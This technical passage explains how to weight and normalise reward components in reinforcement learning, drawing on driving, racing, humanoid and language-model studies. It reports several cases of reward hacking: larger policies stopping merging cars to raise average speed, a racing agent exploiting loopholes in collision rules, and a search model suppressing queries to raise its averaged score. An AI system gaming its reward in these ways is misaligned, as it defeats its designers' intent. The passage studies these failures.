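The lander loses 0.3 points for each step its main engine runs at full power, or 15 points per second at 50 steps per second. If an engineer doubles the control rate to 100 steps per second and keeps the thrust the same, the penalty rises to 30 points per second. The landing bonus is still 100 points, and the position component's total also stays the same because it adds up changes in distance. The fuel penalty has therefore doubled relative to the landing bonus, although no weight has changed.

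Discounting complicates this because, if γ stays at 0.99, the controller's horizon of about 100 steps now covers one second instead of two. A landing five seconds away used to add 8.1 points to the current return and now adds 0.7. To keep the old horizon in seconds, the engineer has to raise γ to the square root of 0.99, about 0.995. A penalty of 1 per step then adds up to about 200 points over an endless episode instead of 100. A fall penalty of 150 would therefore have kept the robot upright at the old control rate but not at the new one.

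The usual correction is to multiply each reward by the length of a time step. The simulator in *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* does this automatically for all the weights. The correction works for components that measure a rate, such as energy used per second. But it makes the reward for a one-off event depend on the step length, which is the error it is meant to remove. A crash penalty of 10 becomes 0.2 with steps of 0.02 seconds and 0.1 with steps of 0.01 seconds.

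Penalties on the change in action between steps need yet another correction. In a smooth movement, doubling the control rate halves each change, so a squared penalty on each change is a quarter as large. There are twice as many changes, so the total penalty halves. Multiplying by the time step, which is also half as long, then reduces the total to a quarter of its original size.

Most of GT Sophy's components avoid these difficulties. Progress is the distance in metres gained since the last observation, and the penalties for leaving the course or touching a wall use the seconds spent doing so. These quantities add up to about the same total at any control rate. But the penalty for touching another car applies on every step with contact, so its total depends on the control rate. Wurman and colleagues ran the agent at 10 decisions per second. They tried rates from 5 to 60 and found no substantial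 gain above 10.

### Reading an exchange rate from the weights

Before training anything, a designer can check whether the weights set sensible exchange rates between components. For a self-driving car, a useful check is to find the crash probability at which the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, built a test on this idea. It compares a trip that succeeds, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that never leaves its parking space. If p is the probability of success, the point of indifference satisfies

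G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the undiscounted total reward.

In an invented example, a car's controller earns 10 points per kilometre, receives a penalty for crashing, and earns nothing for staying parked. Completing a 10 km trip earns 100 points, and crashing halfway earns 50 minus the penalty.

| Crash penalty | Total for a crash halfway | Crash probability at indifference | Kilometres per crash |
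|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 100% | 5 |
| 100 | −50 | 67% | 10 |
| 1,000 | −950 | 9.5% | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | −999,950 | 0.01% | 100,000 |

The last column is the crash penalty divided by the reward per kilometre. At a reward of 10 per kilometre, 100 km of driving offsets even a crash penalty of 1,000. If the reward function also deducts 20 points for failing to set out, it favours driving at even higher risk. With a crash penalty of 100, driving then scores higher than staying parked at any crash probability below 80 per cent.

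Knox and colleagues applied the test to published research on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. They collected 19 publications, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and examined 10 closely, usually with help from the researchers who wrote them. Nine of the 10 gave enough information for the calculation. Under seven of these nine rewards, a car that crashed halfway earned more than a car that stayed parked. None of the nine required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of these drunk teenagers by multiplying the average for their age group by 37. Even the strictest reward would have favoured a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as they did over staying parked.

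These results describe the rewards, not the trained cars, which might have driven better or worse. One of the nine rewards came from a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge it by real-road standards. The calculation also leaves out discounting, which nearly all the researchers used in training. Even so, the gap is far too large for these details to explain.

One practical argument for low crash penalties is that an untrained controller crashes constantly. With a realistic penalty, it may correctly learn not to drive at all, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest either starting from a policy that already drives fairly well or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. MacGlashan and colleagues phased in a simulated walker's fall penalty for a similar reason.

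The review also found that 13 of the 19 rewards clearly contained shaping, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane. Knox and colleagues closely examined the publications for eight of those 13, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true objective. In one of them, the researchers reported that their car failed to take the best racing line partly because the reward kept it in the middle of the track.

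Overlapping components can also distort the exchange rate between objectives. If one component penalises collisions and another penalises repair bills, the controller is penalised twice for denting a bumper, and neither weight alone gives the total penalty.

Only one of the 10 publications fully stated its reward, discount factor, termination rule and step length. Without the last three, a reader cannot work out how the weights affect the controller's behaviour, as the example of the falling robot shows.

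Researchers in eight of the closely examined cases described how they had chosen their weights. All eight had trained a controller, watched it, adjusted the weights or components, and repeated this until they were satisfied. Knox and colleagues propose setting the weights outside the training process instead, by expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of death would cost $11.60, which a designer could add directly to the cost of fuel.

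Expressing the weights in money would not fix a badly chosen component, however. Suppose a reward is proportional to the distance covered. A taxi that always stops halfway then scores the same as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting out. Most passengers would much prefer the second taxi, but changing the weight on distance would leave the two scores equal.

### Wrong weights and more capable agents

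Weights chosen by trial and error also depend on the learner. The designer has tested them only against the policies that one learning algorithm found in limited training, and a more capable learner may find different policies.

In the example of the four delivery policies, suppose the designer values speed and economy equally but trains on speed + 0.4 × economy. Training a small network that can learn only B and D will produce B, which is also better than D by the designer's own standard. A larger network can also learn A, and training will produce A because it scores 10.8 on the training reward, compared with 9.8 for B. The designer's true total, speed + economy, then falls from 14 to 12.

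Pan and colleagues looked for this effect in 2022. They used two traffic simulations, a model of a city's response to COVID-19, a simulator of insulin treatment for diabetes, and Riverraid. For each setting they wrote a "true" reward and one or more flawed versions, nine in all. They trained agents on the flawed rewards and scored them on the true ones. To vary the agents' capability, they mainly changed network size, by factors of between a hundred and ten thousand. Four of the nine flawed rewards had the right components but a wrong weight.

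| Setting | Component with too little weight | Did larger networks lower the true reward? | Was there an abrupt change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Cost to health | No | No |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement | No | No |

The other five rewards measured the wrong quantity or measured it in too few places. Four of these led to a lower true reward, and three of the four involved an abrupt change. Wrong components were therefore more harmful than wrong weights in these experiments. But there were only nine cases, and Pan and colleagues chose how wrong to make each weight, so the comparison doesn't show that misweighting is generally safe. Riverraid also looks worse when capability is measured by training time. With a fixed network and longer training, the true reward first rose along with the misweighted one and then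 fell.

In the clearest example of an abrupt change, one component of the reward was wrong. A learned policy controlled some of the cars joining a motorway, and it was rewarded for high average speed instead of short journeys. Small networks merged their cars into the traffic, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. The many cars on the motorway could then keep moving fast, so average speed rose, but the people in the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

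One case in the COVID-19 simulation falls between the two kinds of error. The true reward combined economic, health and political costs, and the flawed one left out the political cost, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than small ones, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But it also put strict rules in place when the public could see few signs of infection, and the true reward counted that as a political cost.

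Checking that the flawed and true rewards usually agree would not have caught these failures. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two over 30 runs of each policy and found it was positive in most cases, including several in which training lowered the true reward.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how this can happen. It treats a learned reward as a weighted sum, αq + (1 − α)s, where q is what people actually want and s is a feature that merely tended to accompany q in the training data. Optimising this reward can increase s at the expense of q. In one small example, optimisation lowers the share of acceptable outputs even though the reward predicted acceptability well during training. The analysis concerns models trained on human preferences, but the argument depends only on the reward being a weighted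 sum.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Their simplest detector did fairly well on two traffic tasks with wrong weights. When it compared a bad policy with a good one, it rated the bad one as more suspicious 81 per cent of the time in one task and 89 per cent in the other. These figures come from only 10 and 12 policies. On the COVID-19 task with the missing political cost, the same detector did slightly worse than chance.

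### The weights in a humanoid robot's reward

Recent robot papers often publish their full reward, which allows the same kind of check. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* trains a robot to copy recorded human movements with these components:

| Component | Weight | Scale σ |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the body's root | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Positions of body parts | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Rotations of body parts | 1.0 | 0.4 |
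| Linear velocities of body parts | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Angular velocities of body parts | 1.0 | 3.14 |
| Squared change in action | −0.1 | – |
| Each joint outside its limits | −10.0 | – |
| Survival | 1.0 | – |

The first five components compare the robot with the recording. Each adds its weight times exp(−error²/σ²) to the reward, so a perfect match adds the full weight and a poor one adds almost nothing. Four of them have a weight of 1.0, but the trade-offs between them also depend on σ, which sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. If the units are metres, radians and seconds, a position error of 10 cm in every body part lowers the reward by 0.105 points per step. A rotation error of 7.6 degrees, a velocity error of 0.33 metres per second or a turning error of 60 degrees per second lowers it by the same amount. A designer who thinks a 7.6-degree error is far worse than a 10 cm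 error should change a weight or a σ.

Doubling the weight on position doubles the reward lost to every position error, but it does not help a robot that is already far from the recording. The component gives almost nothing at an error of 1 metre and still only about 0.0001 at 90 cm, so moving closer barely increases the reward. Raising σ makes the component reward progress from farther away, but it also reduces the reward lost to small errors.

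The joint-limit penalty shows how a weight can interact with the end of an episode. With a perfect match and no penalties, the robot earns 5.5 points per step. One joint outside its limits subtracts 10, so the robot earns at most −4.5. The table has no separate penalty for falling. If a fall ends the episode, a robot that could not bring the joint back within its limits would score higher by falling, because it would stop losing points. If it could recover quickly, it would do better to continue, since it could again earn up to 5.5 points per step.

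Researchers often test what a component contributes by removing it, which amounts to setting its weight to zero, and training again. *RuN* (2025) reports such a test for another humanoid that combines imitation with a walking task. Without the task reward, the robot imitated human motion better but failed at the task. This fits the previous section's result that, at the optimum, raising a component's weight cannot lower its return. The test compares the chosen weight only with zero, so it does not show what halving or doubling the weight would do.

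*Accelerating and Scaling MPC-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2026) compares two controllers that differ in one group of reward components. One controller is rewarded for following a commanded velocity, and the other for following a motion planner's predictions. The researchers kept the shared penalties and their weights identical so that they could attribute any difference in walking to this group. That is a sound way to isolate the change, but the same penalty weights can have different effects in the two controllers. If an error in following the planner loses more reward than an equally common error in velocity, the controller that follows the planner will move more roughly to avoid it.

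### Tuning the racing agent

Wurman and colleagues describe GT Sophy's reward as a hand-tuned linear combination of eight kinds of component. They set the weights for each of three tracks.

| Component | What it measures on each step |
|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the track, or nothing while off course |
| Off course | Seconds off course × speed², as a penalty |
| Wall | Seconds touching a wall × speed², as a penalty |
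| Tyre slip | Amount and angle of slip, summed over four tyres, as a penalty |
| Passing | Metres gained or lost against each nearby opponent |
| Any collision | A fixed penalty for contact with another car |
| Rear-end collision | The squared difference in velocity when hitting a car in front, as a penalty |
| Unsporting collision | A fixed extra penalty for contact that is likely to be the agent's fault |

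The raw sizes of these components differ enormously. A car at 300 km/h covers 8.3 metres in one step of a tenth of a second. If it spends that step off course, the squared-speed formula gives a penalty of 0.1 × 300² = 9,000. With equal weights, that penalty would be over a thousand times the progress the car could have made. On the fastest track, Sarthe, Wurman and colleagues used speed instead of its square to keep the values from becoming too large, which reduces the penalty in this example to 30. They also doubled the off-course penalty in the two hardest chicanes and withheld the passing reward there, because cutting those corners was so advantageous.

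Removing the off-course penalty made the agent slower as well as more likely to leave the track. In time trials on the Maggiore track, the full reward gave an average lap of 114.47 seconds, with 98 per cent of laps inside the boundaries. Without the penalty, the average was 115.07 seconds and only 90 per cent of laps stayed inside. The slower laps are surprising, because a driver who no longer has to respect the boundaries should be able to go at least as fast. Lap time is not quite the same as discounted progress, but the most likely explanation is that the penalty was helping the agent to learn. Wurman and colleagues describe the progress reward and the time-trial penalties as shaping rewards that gave the agent quick feedback.

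With a reward for progress alone, an agent behind a fast opponent learned to follow it and collect a steady reward without risking a collision. The passing reward, an extra reward for gaining ground on opponents, made overtaking worthwhile. The agent loses the same amount when an opponent gains ground on it, so it cannot profit from letting a car go by and passing it again. In team races against a slightly weaker version of GT Sophy, the average team score was 19.7 with the passing reward and 14.9 without it.

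Collisions were the hardest part to tune. Racing stewards judge who was to blame, and their rules are vague. According to Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship*, the developers considered training a classifier to assign blame but had too few labelled collisions. They wrote their own rules instead, but the agent found loopholes in each version that let it hit opponents without being penalised. Wurman and colleagues eventually penalised every collision, whoever caused it, and added further penalties for the worst kinds. When they removed parts of these penalties, the agent became noticeably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged it much too unsporting.

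A larger weight on collisions did not solve the problem at Sarthe, where it made the agent very timid. The any-collision penalty applies even to contact the agent did nothing to cause, and the surest way to avoid such contact is to keep away from other cars. Raising the weight therefore discouraged close racing as well as bad driving. Wurman and colleagues added the unsporting-collision component, which targets bad driving more directly. They needed a new component because no weighting of the existing ones could distinguish contact caused by bad driving from contact the agent did nothing to cause.

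How the agent raced also depended on which policy the team chose after training with the final weights. The team saved thousands of slightly different policies during training and first kept those on the Pareto front for lap time, off-course driving and collisions. Further tests and a human committee narrowed the choice, and professional test drivers gave their opinions on the finalists. For the final race at Sarthe, the team used one policy for the crowded first 2,100 metres and a more competitive one for the rest.

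Later work has automated part of this search. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write the reward components and choose their weights from a short description of the task. A second model compared the trained agents' driving in pairs and picked the better agent from each pair, and a person commented on the winner before the next round. On one track with one car, the system produced agents competitive with GT Sophy, whose reward had been refined by experts over a long period.

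Training a full-strength agent takes about ten days, so Ma and colleagues filter the candidate rewards before training. They check whether each candidate gives a higher average reward per step to the driving segment that the second model preferred in each pair it compared. If a reward agrees with 8 comparisons out of 10, its score is (2 × 8 − 10) / 10 = 0.6. A score of 1 means full agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The filter automates the basic check that Knox and colleagues made by hand when they compared a crashed car with a parked one.

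Averaging reward over steps suits a race that is practically endless for the agent, but it would miss the robot's incentive to fall, which appears only in the total return. Standing earns the robot an average of −1 per step, and falling at once earns −50. The flawed reward therefore ranks standing above falling, as would anyone who prefers standing, and it passes the filter.

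## Balancing and normalising components during training

Most learning algorithms rescale rewards, or numbers calculated from them, before updating the policy. Some kinds of rescaling preserve the designer's trade-off between components, while others replace the designer's weights with different ones, which can keep changing as the controller learns.

### Normalising the total or each component

Many robot controllers learn through policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely if it led to a higher return than expected and less likely if it led to a lower one. The action's **advantage** is the actual return minus the expected return. A second network, the critic, usually estimates the expected return.

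Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard method of this kind. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) point out that common PPO software rescales the advantages in each batch of experience to a standard deviation of 1. Rescaling the total advantage preserves the trade-off between components because it divides them all by the same number, but rescaling each component separately changes the trade-off.

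Suppose a walking robot's reward has a progress component and an energy component, each with a weight of 1. Across a batch, the progress advantages have a standard deviation of 10 and the energy advantages have a standard deviation of 0.5. They are uncorrelated, and both average zero. One action loses 4 points of progress and saves 1 point of energy.

| | Progress | Energy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
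| Raw advantage | −4 | +1 | −3 |
| Total normalised | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Each component normalised | −0.4 | +2 | +1.6 |

Normalising the total reward still makes the action less likely, but normalising each component separately makes it more likely. Separate normalisation changes the effective weight of component i from wᵢ to wᵢ/σᵢ, where σᵢ is the component's standard deviation in the batch. Energy therefore counts 20 times as much per point as progress, although the designer gave them equal weights.

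Dividing each component by its standard deviation σᵢ makes the result independent of the component's units, since a change of units scales σᵢ by the same factor. However, the designer no longer controls the relative weighting of the components. If the robot learns to move smoothly and its energy use varies half as much, the effective weight on energy doubles. If the software multiplies a component by its weight before normalising it, the weight cancels out.

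Munn and colleagues wanted to treat the components separately but keep their relative sizes, so they subtracted each component's own average and divided all the components by the standard deviation of the total (the middle row of the table). Their method scored 4.6 per cent higher than ordinary PPO on average across 13 simulated robot tasks. It also adjusts updates that conflict between components, so that figure does not measure the effect of normalisation alone.

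Sometimes the designer wants the components to have equal influence. *Keeping Jerk in Check* (2026) trains a legged robot on more than one task and normalises the advantages for each task, so that a task with widely varying rewards does not dominate the others.

### Where the weights enter the update

PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy. In a typical setting, once an action has become 1.2 times as likely as before the update, a positive advantage has no further effect, but a negative one can still lower the action's probability.

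Because of this limit, the update can depend on when the algorithm applies the weights. Suppose an action has advantages of +3 and −2 on two equally weighted components, and has already become 1.3 times as likely. If PPO adds the components first, the total is positive, so the limit prevents any further increase. If it applies the limit to each component first, only the −2 has an effect, and the action becomes less likely. Both procedures give the same update while the change in probability stays within the limit.

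Ambadkar and colleagues apply the limit to each component before weighting the results. They compared this with weighting first, using hypervolume as one measure. For two components, hypervolume is the area of all the return pairs that at least one trained policy matches or beats, measured from a fixed, poor reference point. Weighting first reduced the hypervolume from 376,000 to 150,000 on a simulated humanoid, from 191,000 to 153,000 on a four-legged robot, and from 130,000 to 123,000 on a hopping robot.

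Their explanation, that adding the components first cancels useful information, cannot be complete, because a weighted sum is supposed to let gains and losses cancel. An action that gains 3 points and loses 2 should count as a gain of 1. By their own analysis, the two procedures differ only when the limit takes effect or when another step, such as normalisation, has treated the components differently.

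### Multi-objective MPO

Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, avoid the problem of scale by not adding the rewards. Their method extends the maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO) algorithm. Each round of training has four steps.

1. Learn a separate Q-function for each component under the current policy.
2. Sample several actions from the current policy in each of a batch of states, and score every action with every Q-function.
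3. For each component k, calculate an improved set of action probabilities, qₖ(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) exp(Qₖ(s, a)/ηₖ). A small ηₖ shifts the probabilities strongly towards high-scoring actions. The algorithm chooses ηₖ so that the average change from the current policy stays within a limit, εₖ.
4. Train one policy network to match all these sets of probabilities as closely as it can, with a further limit on its total change.

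The algorithm measures change by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Instead of weights, the designer sets a limit εₖ on how far each component can move the policy. A component with a larger limit can move the policy further, and one with a limit of zero has no influence.

Suppose a controller brakes or coasts with equal probability. Braking scores 1 point more on safety, and coasting scores 1 point more on economy. For safety alone, a limit of 0.01 raises the probability of braking from 50 to about 57 per cent. For economy alone, a limit of 0.002 lowers it from 50 to about 47 per cent. If nothing else restricts the policy, the best combined fit is the average of the two results, so the controller brakes about 52 per cent of the time after one round.

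If all the safety rewards are multiplied by 20, the algorithm has to make η for safety 20 times as large to stay within the same limit. The ratio Q/η and the probabilities therefore stay the same. A weighted sum with weights of 0.1 on safety and 0.9 on economy would instead switch from coasting, which originally wins by 0.9 to 0.1, to braking, which wins by 2 to 0.9 after the change.

The same property can be a drawback. If every available action uses almost the same amount of fuel, the fuel component hardly affects which action a weighted sum favours. Multi-objective MPO instead lowers η until the fuel component uses its full allowance, so tiny differences, or errors in the Q-function, can change the policy as much as large differences would. Since η is shared across states, a component still has more effect in states where its reward varies more between actions. But the method doesn't let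 a designer specify a fixed trade-off, such as that one crash counts as much as 1,000 litres of fuel.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues first checked multi-objective MPO on a problem with one state, three actions and two components. With the original rewards, it learned much the same policies as a weighted sum. They then multiplied one component's rewards by 20. The weighted-sum learner switched to the best action for that component, even when the weights favoured the other component. Multi-objective MPO learned the same policies as before.

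They also compared the two methods on simulated robots, training policies with a wide range of weights or limits. The hypervolumes below are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Weighted sum | Multi-objective MPO |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid running, partway through training | 1.1 million | 3.3 million |
| Humanoid running, after training | 6.4 million | 7.1 million |
| Humanoid running, energy penalty × 10 | 26 million | 69 million |
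| Robot hand pressing a block | 16.2 | 16.4 |
| Robot hand turning a dial | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Robot hand orienting a peg | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| Humanoid copying recorded motion | 0.00000386 | 0.00000341 |

Multi-objective MPO outperformed the weighted sum by the most on the running humanoid, where its hypervolume was 3 times as large partway through training and about 2.7 times as large when the energy penalty was badly scaled. The two methods tied on the peg-orienting task, where the components support one another and have similar scales. The weighted sum did better on the recorded-motion task. Abdolmaleki and colleagues discount that result because the extra hypervolume came from policies that gave far too much or too little importance to matching joint velocities. Their objection is reasonable, but extreme policies add to hypervolume on the other tasks too.

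Another test on the running humanoid shows that the separate Q-functions accounted for much of the improvement. An ordinary MPO learner with a single Q-function for the weighted total reached a hypervolume of 2.2 million. Learning a Q-function for each component and then taking the weighted sum raised it to 26 million, and replacing the weights with limits raised it to 69 million.

### Several critics for one robot

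PPO can also use a separate critic for each component or group of components. *Contact-Guided Exploration for Non-Prehensile Locomanipulation with Multi-Critic RL* (Tolomei, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to train a four-legged robot with an arm to push boxes and move chairs without gripping them. Until the robot finds a useful way to touch the chair, it receives almost no reward for moving it but is still penalised for abrupt movements, so it can easily learn to avoid contact altogether.

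They added a reward for bringing the arm close to a promising contact point, such as a chair leg, and divided the reward into three groups. One network with three outputs estimates a value for each group. The algorithm calculates an advantage from each output and adds the three with these weights:

| Group | Weight up to step 5,000 | Weight after step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the object to its target | 0.75 | 0.75 |
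| Approaching a contact point | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Smoothness and safety | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The weights change linearly between the two steps. The approach reward helps the robot at first, but if it stayed strong, the robot might continue to favour following the contact points over moving the chair.

Using a separate critic for each reward component does not by itself change the trade-off between objectives. If the critics are accurate and use the same discount factor, the weighted sum of their advantages equals the advantage of the weighted total reward, for the same reason that component values add up. The practical difference is that when the weights change, a single critic has to adjust its estimates to the new total, whereas separate critics can keep theirs and the algorithm combines them with the new weights.

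Tolomei and colleagues report that their method significantly outperformed PPO with a single reward and a multi-critic version with fixed weights. One of their baselines used a single critic with a similar weight schedule, which most directly tests whether the separate critics help. They tuned their method's schedule on the chair-moving task and used it unchanged for the other tasks. They also ran the chair-moving controller on a real robot, with chairs of different shapes and masses.

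Some robot papers use "multi-critic" in another sense. *SkillX* (2026) trains a humanoid footballer with one critic for each skill. A command selects or blends the critics, so they predict returns for different tasks rather than for parts of one task's reward.

### Normalising within small groups

Some methods don't use a critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is common in language-model training, generates several responses to the same prompt. Each response's advantage is its total reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *GR2PO* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots by comparing returns across many simulated copies at each time step.

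*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing by each group's own standard deviation can discard information about the components. Its example has two responses, each given a reward of 0 or 1 on two objectives. If one response satisfies neither objective and the other satisfies one, the totals are (0, 1). The average is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.71, and the advantages are (−0.71, +0.71). If the better response satisfies both objectives, the totals are (0, 2). The average and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages are again (−0.71, +0.71), and satisfying both objectives counts no more than satisfying one.

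Normalisation can cancel the effect of the designer's weights in the same way. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and correct formatting has a weight of 0.1. In one group, both responses are correct but only one has the right format, so the totals are (1, 1.1). In another group, both have the right format but only one is correct, so the totals are (0.1, 1.1). GRPO gives advantages of (−0.71, +0.71) in both groups. Normalising the total preserves the trade-off within a group, but the divisor differs between groups, and here it removes the tenfold difference in weight.

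Liu and colleagues' remedy, GDPO, normalises each component within the group, multiplies it by its weight and adds the results. A response that is better on both objectives gets an advantage of 1.41 instead of 0.71. In the weighted example, a difference in format gives 0.07 and a difference in correctness gives 0.71, as the designer intended. GDPO then normalises these sums over the whole batch, which keeps their relative sizes.

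GDPO does not distinguish all the cases that GRPO treats alike. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one objective and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so each response totals 1. The normalised scores are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15). Liu and colleagues say that each set is non-zero. With equal weights, however, the two sets sum to zero, so the policy still receives no signal.

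Like any method that normalises components separately, GDPO also changes their effective weights. If 8 of 16 responses have the right format, the standard deviation of the format reward is 0.52. If 15 of 16 do, it is 0.25, so each difference in format counts about twice as much. When all 16 have the right format, the format reward gives no signal.

### How well GDPO worked

Liu and colleagues first trained two small language models to call software tools. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward was 0 or 1. These are averages over five runs:

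| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3 billion parameters | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Leaving out the division gives (0, 1) and (0, 2) different advantages, but the complete failure on format suggests that this does not solve the problem. One likely reason is that differences in correctness were much larger than differences in format and dominated the updates. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting music into programs, describes GDPO and gives this kind of dominance as the reason to normalise each component. GDPO's gain in format may come partly from giving format a larger effective weight, but its accuracy improved too.

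In a second experiment, models solved mathematics problems and earned one reward for a correct answer and another for using no more than 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.8 per cent on AIME, a set of competition problems, but exceeded the length limit in 91.5 per cent of responses. After GRPO, it scored 23.1 per cent and exceeded the limit in 10.8 per cent of responses. After GDPO, it scored 29.4 per cent and exceeded the limit in 6.5 per cent. GDPO therefore made the answers much shorter with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas GRPO lowered accuracy by more than six percentage points. The results were closer on other problem sets, and GRPO was slightly more accurate on some of them for the larger models.

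Changing the weights often had little effect under either method. Models learned to stay within the length limit much more easily than to answer correctly, and earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit, and the rate changed clearly only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

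Liu and colleagues got better results by redefining the length reward so that only correct answers could earn it. With GDPO, this raised the same model's AIME accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent and its share of overlong answers from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent, but the share of overlong answers rose from 2.1 to 29.2 per cent. With the redefined reward, lowering the weight on length steadily increased the number of overlong answers.

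The last experiment added a third reward, for code that ran without errors. GDPO and GRPO solved similar numbers of programming problems, but GDPO produced fewer overlong answers and fewer bugs on all four problem sets. Other researchers have since adopted GDPO. For example, *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) used it to train a search agent.

### Component rewards in a game search engine

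Balancing the components is worthwhile only if they improve the result. Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search*, using a language model that turns a player's query into a search plan. The plan contains the kind of search the player wants, a cleaned-up version of the query, suggested extra queries and attributes such as genre.

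The seven rewards had equal weights. One scored the search results as a whole, another checked the format, and the other five scored separate parts of the plan. Two policies were trained from the same starting model, one on all seven rewards and the other on only the search-result and format rewards.

| | Search-result reward | Average of all rewards | Ranking of games players wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
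| Before this training | 0.701 | 0.836 | 45.2 |
| Search-result reward and format only | 0.732 | 0.820 | 50.6 |
| All seven rewards | 0.715 | 0.861 | 54.1 |

The policy trained mainly on search results scored higher on that reward but lower on the final ranking, measured by NDCG@20. This measure is higher when the games that players later chose and played appear near the top of the first 20 results.

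Choi and colleagues conclude that a single reward cannot identify which part of a model's plan caused a good or bad result. Another possible explanation is that the other rewards corrected flaws in the search-result reward, which was based on a language model's judgement of relevance rather than on what players did, and did not count queries for which the policy wrongly decided not to search. Either way, the intermediate components improved the outcome even though they lowered the score on the reward closest to it.

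Averaging the rewards caused a different problem. When the model did not search or suggested no extra queries, the corresponding reward was left out of the average. Suppose six rewards average 0.85 and the reward for extra queries is 0.63. The overall score is 0.82 with the extra queries and 0.85 without them, so the model scores higher by suggesting none.

The policies in the table learned from a fixed collection of responses. When Choi and colleagues used GRPO instead, which generates new responses throughout training, the model learned to suppress extra queries and to avoid searching. GDPO stopped both behaviours, but the final ranking became substantially worse. Choi and colleagues think this was mainly because the model changed how it extracted attributes, which strongly affect the ranking.

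### Removing components one at a time

In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) tested each component of a reward for language models that use software tools. Two components, weighted 0.5 each, measured whether the tool calls were valid and whether they covered the required steps. Smaller weights went to choosing the right tools (0.2), avoiding unnecessary calls (0.15) and filling in the right values (0.1). The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the full reward, then retrained it with each component removed in turn.

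| Reward | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
| Full reward | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Without validity | 23.8 | 30.7 | 74.8 |
| Without coverage | 26.6 | 29.0 | 76.7 |
| Without tool choice | 23.0 | 27.8 | 75.8 |
| Without the penalty for extra calls | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Without argument values | 30.6 | 24.5 | 77.6 |
| Stricter penalty for extra calls | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

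BFCL Multi-Turn tests sequences of tool calls, τ²-bench tests conversations with simulated customers, and T-Eval tests separate skills such as planning. Removing any reward component lowered at least one score, but removing some components also raised another. Without the reward for argument values, the model did better on BFCL Multi-Turn but much worse on τ²-bench, so whether to include that reward depends on what the model is for.

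A component's weight was a poor guide to its effect. Removing tool choice, with a weight of 0.2, lowered the three scores by 9.2 points in total, compared with 3.5 points for coverage, with a weight of 0.5. A badly designed component was also worse than none. The full reward allows some extra calls without penalty, for example six calls in a task that needs four. The stricter version in the last row, which penalises every call beyond the four needed, lowered the total by more than removing the penalty did.

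These differences may not all be reliable. Abdelaziz and colleagues also repeated the training with examples generated by a different language model. They describe the results as within noise, but the same 4-billion-parameter model's BFCL score fell by 6.4 points, more than it fell when they removed any single component.

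## Learning a separate value for each component

To learn a separate value for each component, the software needs the individual rewards on every step and a rule for turning them into long-term values. Most such rules are variants of Q-learning, which builds up a Q-function from experience. In its simplest form, Q-learning stores a table with one number for each pair of state and action. When the controller takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the algorithm moves the stored number a small way towards a target:

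target = r + γQ(s′, a′)

The target adds the reward just received to the current forecast for the next state. That forecast depends on the next action, a′, which ordinary Q-learning assumes will be the one with the highest stored value.

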